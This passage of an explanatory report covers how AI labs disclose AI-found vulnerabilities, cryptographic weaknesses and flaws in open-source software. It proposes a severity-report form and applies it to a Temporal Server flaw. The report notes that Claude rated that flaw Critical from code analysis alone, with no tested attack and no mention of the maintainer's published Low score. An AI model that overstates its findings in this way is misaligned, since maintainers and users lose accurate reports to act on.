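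Bitcoin suffered the most visible damage. It uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has approved a payment, so anyone who could recover the secret keys could steal coins. The price fell by more than a quarter, from about $59,600 on December 1 to $43,200 on December 5, according to The Rupture Brief. The joint statement raised the price by about 3% within three minutes, but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon. Most traders knew no more than anyone else, so the fall is evidence of fear but not of how severe the weaknesses are.

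The lack of detail encouraged people to play down the findings as well as exaggerate them. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, observed that people had read the same NSA notice as "All cryptography is broken" and as "Everything is fine". Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That fairly described the public evidence, but a lack of public evidence means little when the labs and the government are withholding the rest.

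### Should the labs have said more?

The main argument for withholding the methods is that no quick fix exists. A lab can publish the details of a software flaw once most users have installed a patch, but replacing an algorithm takes years, and attackers could use a published method throughout that time. Even a hint could help them, just as a rough description can be enough for a model to find a software flaw. A rival lab that knew an attack existed, and which algorithm it affected, would know where to direct its computing power.

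Hurst adds that the advice is the same whoever is right about the elliptic curves, since everyone should move to post-quantum cryptography anyway. The final goal is the same, but organizations also have to decide which systems to replace first and what to use in the meantime.

Soghoian makes the most detailed case against secrecy. He fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and disables important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so they can't correct the rumors. He also thinks the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

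Secrecy also prevents the checking that cryptographers normally rely on. The labs argued in defense of their tests that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. The Rupture Brief notes that the labs were using this argument to defend findings that outsiders can't examine. OpenAI seems to have had doubts about such research. According to an article in The Information quoted by int08h, its chief research officer had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography.

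The case for withholding the methods is strong, but it doesn't justify withholding everything about severity. The labs could give a minimum cost, for example that recovering one key would take at least $100 million of computing with the best method they know. This would reveal very little about how the attack works, and a hospital could reasonably conclude that nobody would spend that much to read its e-mail. The labs would also have to state whether an attacker pays the full cost for every key. If the attacker has to do most of the work only once, each further key could be cheap, and ordinary users would be in much more danger.

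The labs could also disclose whether they found the same weakness, and how many cryptographers outside the labs and the government have checked it. Hash commitments to the unpublished papers would let outsiders later confirm what each lab knew in December, but not that the mathematics is correct.

Whether to name the algorithm is a harder decision. Naming it would draw attackers' attention, but Valsorda and others have already pointed to 256-bit curves. If those curves are the ones affected, keeping the name secret now protects little. If they aren't, attackers may go after the wrong algorithm while the name stays secret, but some companies will also replace the wrong one first.

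## What a severity report should contain

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses, they had no common standard for stating severity while withholding the method. Standards exist for software flaws, some AI tests and disasters involving AI, and labs can borrow from all of them when writing a severity report.

### What existing standards cover

ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018), the main international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities, is written for vendors. Its table of contents, as published by the German standards institute DIN, lists impact, severity and revision history among the parts of an advisory, the public notice about a flaw. An AI lab usually finds flaws in other people's software, so most of the standard applies to the maintainer who receives the lab's report. CERT/CC's disclosure guide covers finders too, but both documents deal mainly with individual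 flaws, so they offer little help with a claim to have found thousands.

Two formats make advisories readable by software. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) has fields for affected versions, CVSS vectors and a revision history. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement records whether a flaw in a component affects a particular product. For example, Paperboat's maintainer could state that the program includes a faulty image library but never calls the faulty routine. Both formats record a supplier's conclusions well, but neither has a standard way to show which parts of a severity claim someone has tested.

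For AI tests, the most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under these criteria, a lab should state how many test questions it used and how it chose them, which safeguards were active, how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the result is. It should also state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it decided this before running the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports with the criteria, which shows that outsiders can use them to grade reports.

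McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. The main gap is that STREAM covers the safeguards on the model but not the defenses on the target, since a biology question has no browser sandbox or network defenders that a tester could remove. A lab could also meet every criterion with a badly designed test, because STREAM grades only the reporting.

Attacks can fall under California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's form has fields for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but no separate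 fields for the number of victims, the damage or the model's share of the work. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Few cyber findings would qualify under California's SB 53. The law counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in a way that greatly raises catastrophic risk. Based on the published facts, the 2026 break-ins by Claude models probably would not have met any of these tests.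 SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover both overstating and understating it. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and most severity ratings concern much smaller harms.

### What maintainers and researchers proposed in 2026

Maintainers mainly want proof that an attack works. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other open-source projects, tells finders to test a working attack before they report anything. The attack has to run against the real program, because models often copy part of the program into a test and attack the copy, an attack that can succeed even when the application is safe. Reports without a working attack get low priority.

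*FAST* (Anderson, 2026) says AI agents must not report "leads", meaning findings that rest only on a tool's reading of the code. It is a draft by one researcher, based on his own bug bounty reports. About a third of his rejected reports lacked a request and response that would let someone reproduce the flaw.

Maintainers also want finders to leave out speculation. Under the rules for AI-assisted reports in the Linux kernel's *Documentation*, finders should give verifiable facts, such as which extra privilege a user gains, and not list theoretical consequences. Anderson bans words like "potential" and "possibly", and tells agents to choose the lower of two levels when both seem to fit. He reasons that companies lower or reject weak reports more often than they raise strong ones. This is sensible advice for someone seeking a bounty, but a bounty shows only that a company accepted a claim. A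 lab that always chose the lower level would understate severity instead of inflating it.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page reserves the private security list for flaws that matter on a correctly configured production system, while raters using FIRST's CVSS assume whatever configuration makes the attack possible. A single score can't reflect both rules, so a report has to describe the configuration in words.

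Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) recommends that reports of AI-found flaws explain whether attackers can reach the faulty code, and that vulnerability records show how flaws could combine into a worse attack. The Eclipse Foundation has published a proposal to include in reports the prompt and the conditions under which the model worked. These details would help a maintainer judge how the model reached its conclusion, but would be of little use in judging how much harm the flaw could do.

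### A form for a single finding

The form below combines these ideas. "Established" means a standard or widely used rule already requires or recommends the item. "Inference" means the item is a suggestion that follows from the cases in earlier sections, but no general standard for vulnerability reports requires it.

| Line | What the lab writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The product, affected versions and what an attacker gains | Established: CVE rules and ISO/IEC 29147 |
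| Vector | The full CVSS vector and its version | Established: FIRST requires the vector |
| Preconditions | The access, knowledge and configuration an attack needs, in words | Partly established: the vector covers some of them |
| Demonstrated | What the attack did, to which version, with which protections on | Partly established: many maintainers require a working attack |
| Inferred | Further harm that seems likely but that nobody has shown | Inference: Feng and colleagues tried a similar field |
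| Ratings | Each assessor's rating, with its date and method | Inference: Anthropic lists the assessors' ratings but not their vectors |
| Exploitation | None known, public exploit or active attacks, with the date | Established: SSVC uses these categories |
| Withheld | What is missing, why, and when the lab will publish it or review the decision | Inference: SB 53 requires reasons for redactions in safety documents |

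The "inferred" line conflicts with the kernel developers' advice, so a lab should leave it out of reports to them. It is useful in other reports, because a likely next step can make a flaw urgent. For Paperboat, the lab would write under "demonstrated" that the uploaded archive gave it control of a test server. It might write under "inferred" that an intruder could probably also read the pupil database on the same machine. A consequence should affect the score only if the rater is confident an attacker can achieve it, which is FIRST's test.

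### The form applied to the Temporal flaw

Temporal Server is an open-source program that keeps long tasks called workflows, such as processing an order, running when machines fail. It keeps different teams' workflows in separate compartments called namespaces. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), versions 1.29.0 to 1.29.4.1 and 1.30.0 to 1.30.2 let a user in one namespace interfere with workflows in another. The program checked the namespace's ID but then acted on a name that the attacker could choose.

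Claude rated CVE-2026-5199 Critical, while Temporal scored it 2.3, Low. Help Net Security attributes the low score partly to a requirement that the attacker's namespace already hold a privileged internal credential. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* page contradicts this, stating that an attacker needs only the "writer" role in a namespace. The privileged credentials belong to the server's own worker process, which the flaw lets the attacker use against other namespaces.

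The table compares the lab's report, from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), with the public CVE record:

| Line | Anthropic's report | CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | None | A CVSS 4.0 vector for a difficult network attack that needs an ordinary account and particular conditions, reveals no data and does limited damage |
| Preconditions | Same cluster of servers | Same cluster, writer role, known or guessed workflow IDs, and internal components with access across namespaces |
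| Demonstrated | Nothing; Claude had only analyzed the code | Not stated |
| Inferred | Manipulating or deleting workflows in other namespaces | Not stated separately |
| Rating | Critical, March | 2.3 (Low), April 1 |
| Exploitation | Not stated | None known, April 1 |
| Withheld | No working attack included; no reason or date given | Not stated |

The gap is clearest in the preconditions line. To fill in that line, somebody at the lab would have had to ask what role the attacker needs and how the attacker would learn the workflow IDs. Anthropic's technical details mention the internal service that makes the attack possible, but not that some installations run without it. The "demonstrated" line is a second warning, because the most severe label was based on an attack that nobody had tried.

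A vector would have revealed the problem too. The illustrative scores below use CVSS 3.1 and assume that the attacker has an ordinary account and can't read any data.

| Assumption | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can delete or alter any workflow at will | 8.1 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| The attacker first has to learn the workflow IDs | 6.8 (Medium) | 8.2 (High) |
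| The damage is also limited to some workflows | 4.2 (Medium) | 4.9 (Medium) |

For an attacker with an ordinary account, the flaw is Critical only if the attack works at will on any workflow and the namespaces count as separately protected. The bottom row shows why a report should give the CVSS version with each rating. Limited damage and a difficult attack give a Medium score in version 3.1, but Temporal's similar answers give a Low score in version 4.0.

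Temporal's score may be too low. The flaw also affected the company's paid cloud service, so Temporal had a reason to prefer a mild rating. It rated the damage Low even though an attacker could delete a workflow, which could be a serious loss for a business that handles payments in it. Because Temporal published its vector, customers can see that judgment and challenge it. They can also see that Temporal's full vector marks the attack as automatable, while CISA's SSVC data in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026) mark it as not automatable.

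Dates on the ratings would also have shown that Anthropic's report left out a score that was already public. Temporal published its score on April 1, but the maintainer's rating was still blank on May 8, when Anthropic sealed the report and, by its own listing, sent it to the maintainer. The page still showed only Claude's Critical rating after Anthropic made it public on May 20. Anthropic now lists the flaw as Low.

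### A form for totals and test results

A report needs different information when it gives a total or a combined test score, because readers can't inspect thousands of findings or hundreds of attempts one by one.

| Line | For a total | For a test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominators | Candidates, reviewed, confirmed, still severe, reported, fixed | Tasks available, tasks used, attempts, successes | STREAM for tests; inference for totals |
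| Selection | How the lab chose the findings for review | How it chose the tasks | STREAM for tests; inference for totals |
| Uncertainty | A range for any estimate | A range and the number of runs | STREAM for tests; inference for totals |
| Defenses | Protections switched off when reviewers tried the attacks | Protections removed from the target and the model | STREAM for the model's safeguards; inference for the target |
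| Effort | Runs, cost, tools and human help | The same, plus time limits | Partly STREAM; inference for cost |
| People | Who rated and reviewed the findings, and who paid them | Who ran and graded the test | Partly SB 53, which covers outside evaluators; inference for payment |
| Corrections | Old and new figures, with the date and reason | The same | Established for advisories; inference for totals and tests |

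The effort line matters because a score can depend more on the tools around a model than on the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Pettersen and Strümke (2026) planted nine weaknesses in a program. A very small model found all nine with a full set of purpose-built tools. Without the handcrafted parts, it found none that the researchers could confirm with a crash. It still named the correct line of code for two, so a report also has to define what counts as success.

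Suppose a lab searches 120 programs that schools use. Its model proposes 4,000 candidate flaws and rates 900 of them High or Critical. An outside firm reviews a random sample of 200 of these 900 and rates 130 (65%) High or Critical. The lab can estimate that about 585 of the 900 are severe, with a 95% range of roughly 530 to 640. It should add that it paid the firm, and that the estimate leaves out any severe flaws among the 3,100 candidates with lower ratings. A statement like this fits in a short paragraph of an announcement.

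If the lab later finds duplicates among the 585, it should publish the corrected count beside the old one. Anthropic (2026) does something similar in its ledger, where an advisory number it published by mistake stays visible with a line through it.

### Attackers, costs and delays

The most serious objection is that details help attackers. The preconditions line is especially risky, since a rough description can be enough for an AI agent to find a flaw. The lab can avoid most of this danger by sending the whole form to the maintainer and publishing the technical lines only after a fix. Until then, the public version could contain only the rating, who gave it and when, and the "withheld" line.

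The exploit can stay private for longer. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises finders not to share an exploit publicly until users can get the fix. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the kernel developers treat AI-found bugs as public from the start, but they ask reporters to say only that a working exploit exists and to provide it privately on request.

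Keeping a flaw secret may also give less protection than it used to. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jacob Bachmeyer quoted Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, as saying that his team was getting duplicate reports. Duplicates show that several researchers can find a flaw, but not that criminals already have. They are therefore a better reason to fix the flaw quickly than to publish its details early.

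Some test results are too sensitive to publish, even after a delay. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. A cryptography lab could do the same with the cost of an attack. Readers would have to trust that body but would no longer depend on the lab alone.

The second objection is that review takes a lot of developers' time. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a report, and CNCF estimates hours to days. At eight hours each, the 4,450 severe findings still unreviewed in May would take one developer about 18 working years. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take less than one working year, but it wouldn't improve the ratings of the other 4,250.

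Most lines of the single-finding form take much less work than a full review. A lab already knows whether it ran the attack and which account it used. If it doesn't know, "not tested" is a useful answer, which Anthropic gave for Temporal. When a lab leaves such facts out, maintainers have to work them out for every report. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Robinson as saying that maintainers now struggle with a flood of real findings as well as worthless ones. Better reports would help maintainers decide which findings to read first, though they would not reduce the number.

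The third objection is that careful reporting could delay an urgent warning, which it would if a lab had to complete every line before sending anything. SB 53 offers a better model, because a developer files a first report by the deadline and can amend it after learning more. If a lab finds signs at midnight that attackers are using a flaw in Paperboat, it should immediately tell the maintainer which versions are affected, what it has seen and how to block the attack, and it can send the vector in the morning.

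An early report can also give two ratings instead of guessing. The lab might write that the flaw is Critical if visitors can upload files without an account and High if they can't, and that it hasn't checked which is true. The maintainer can probably say which in a minute, and the lab can then record the new rating and its date.
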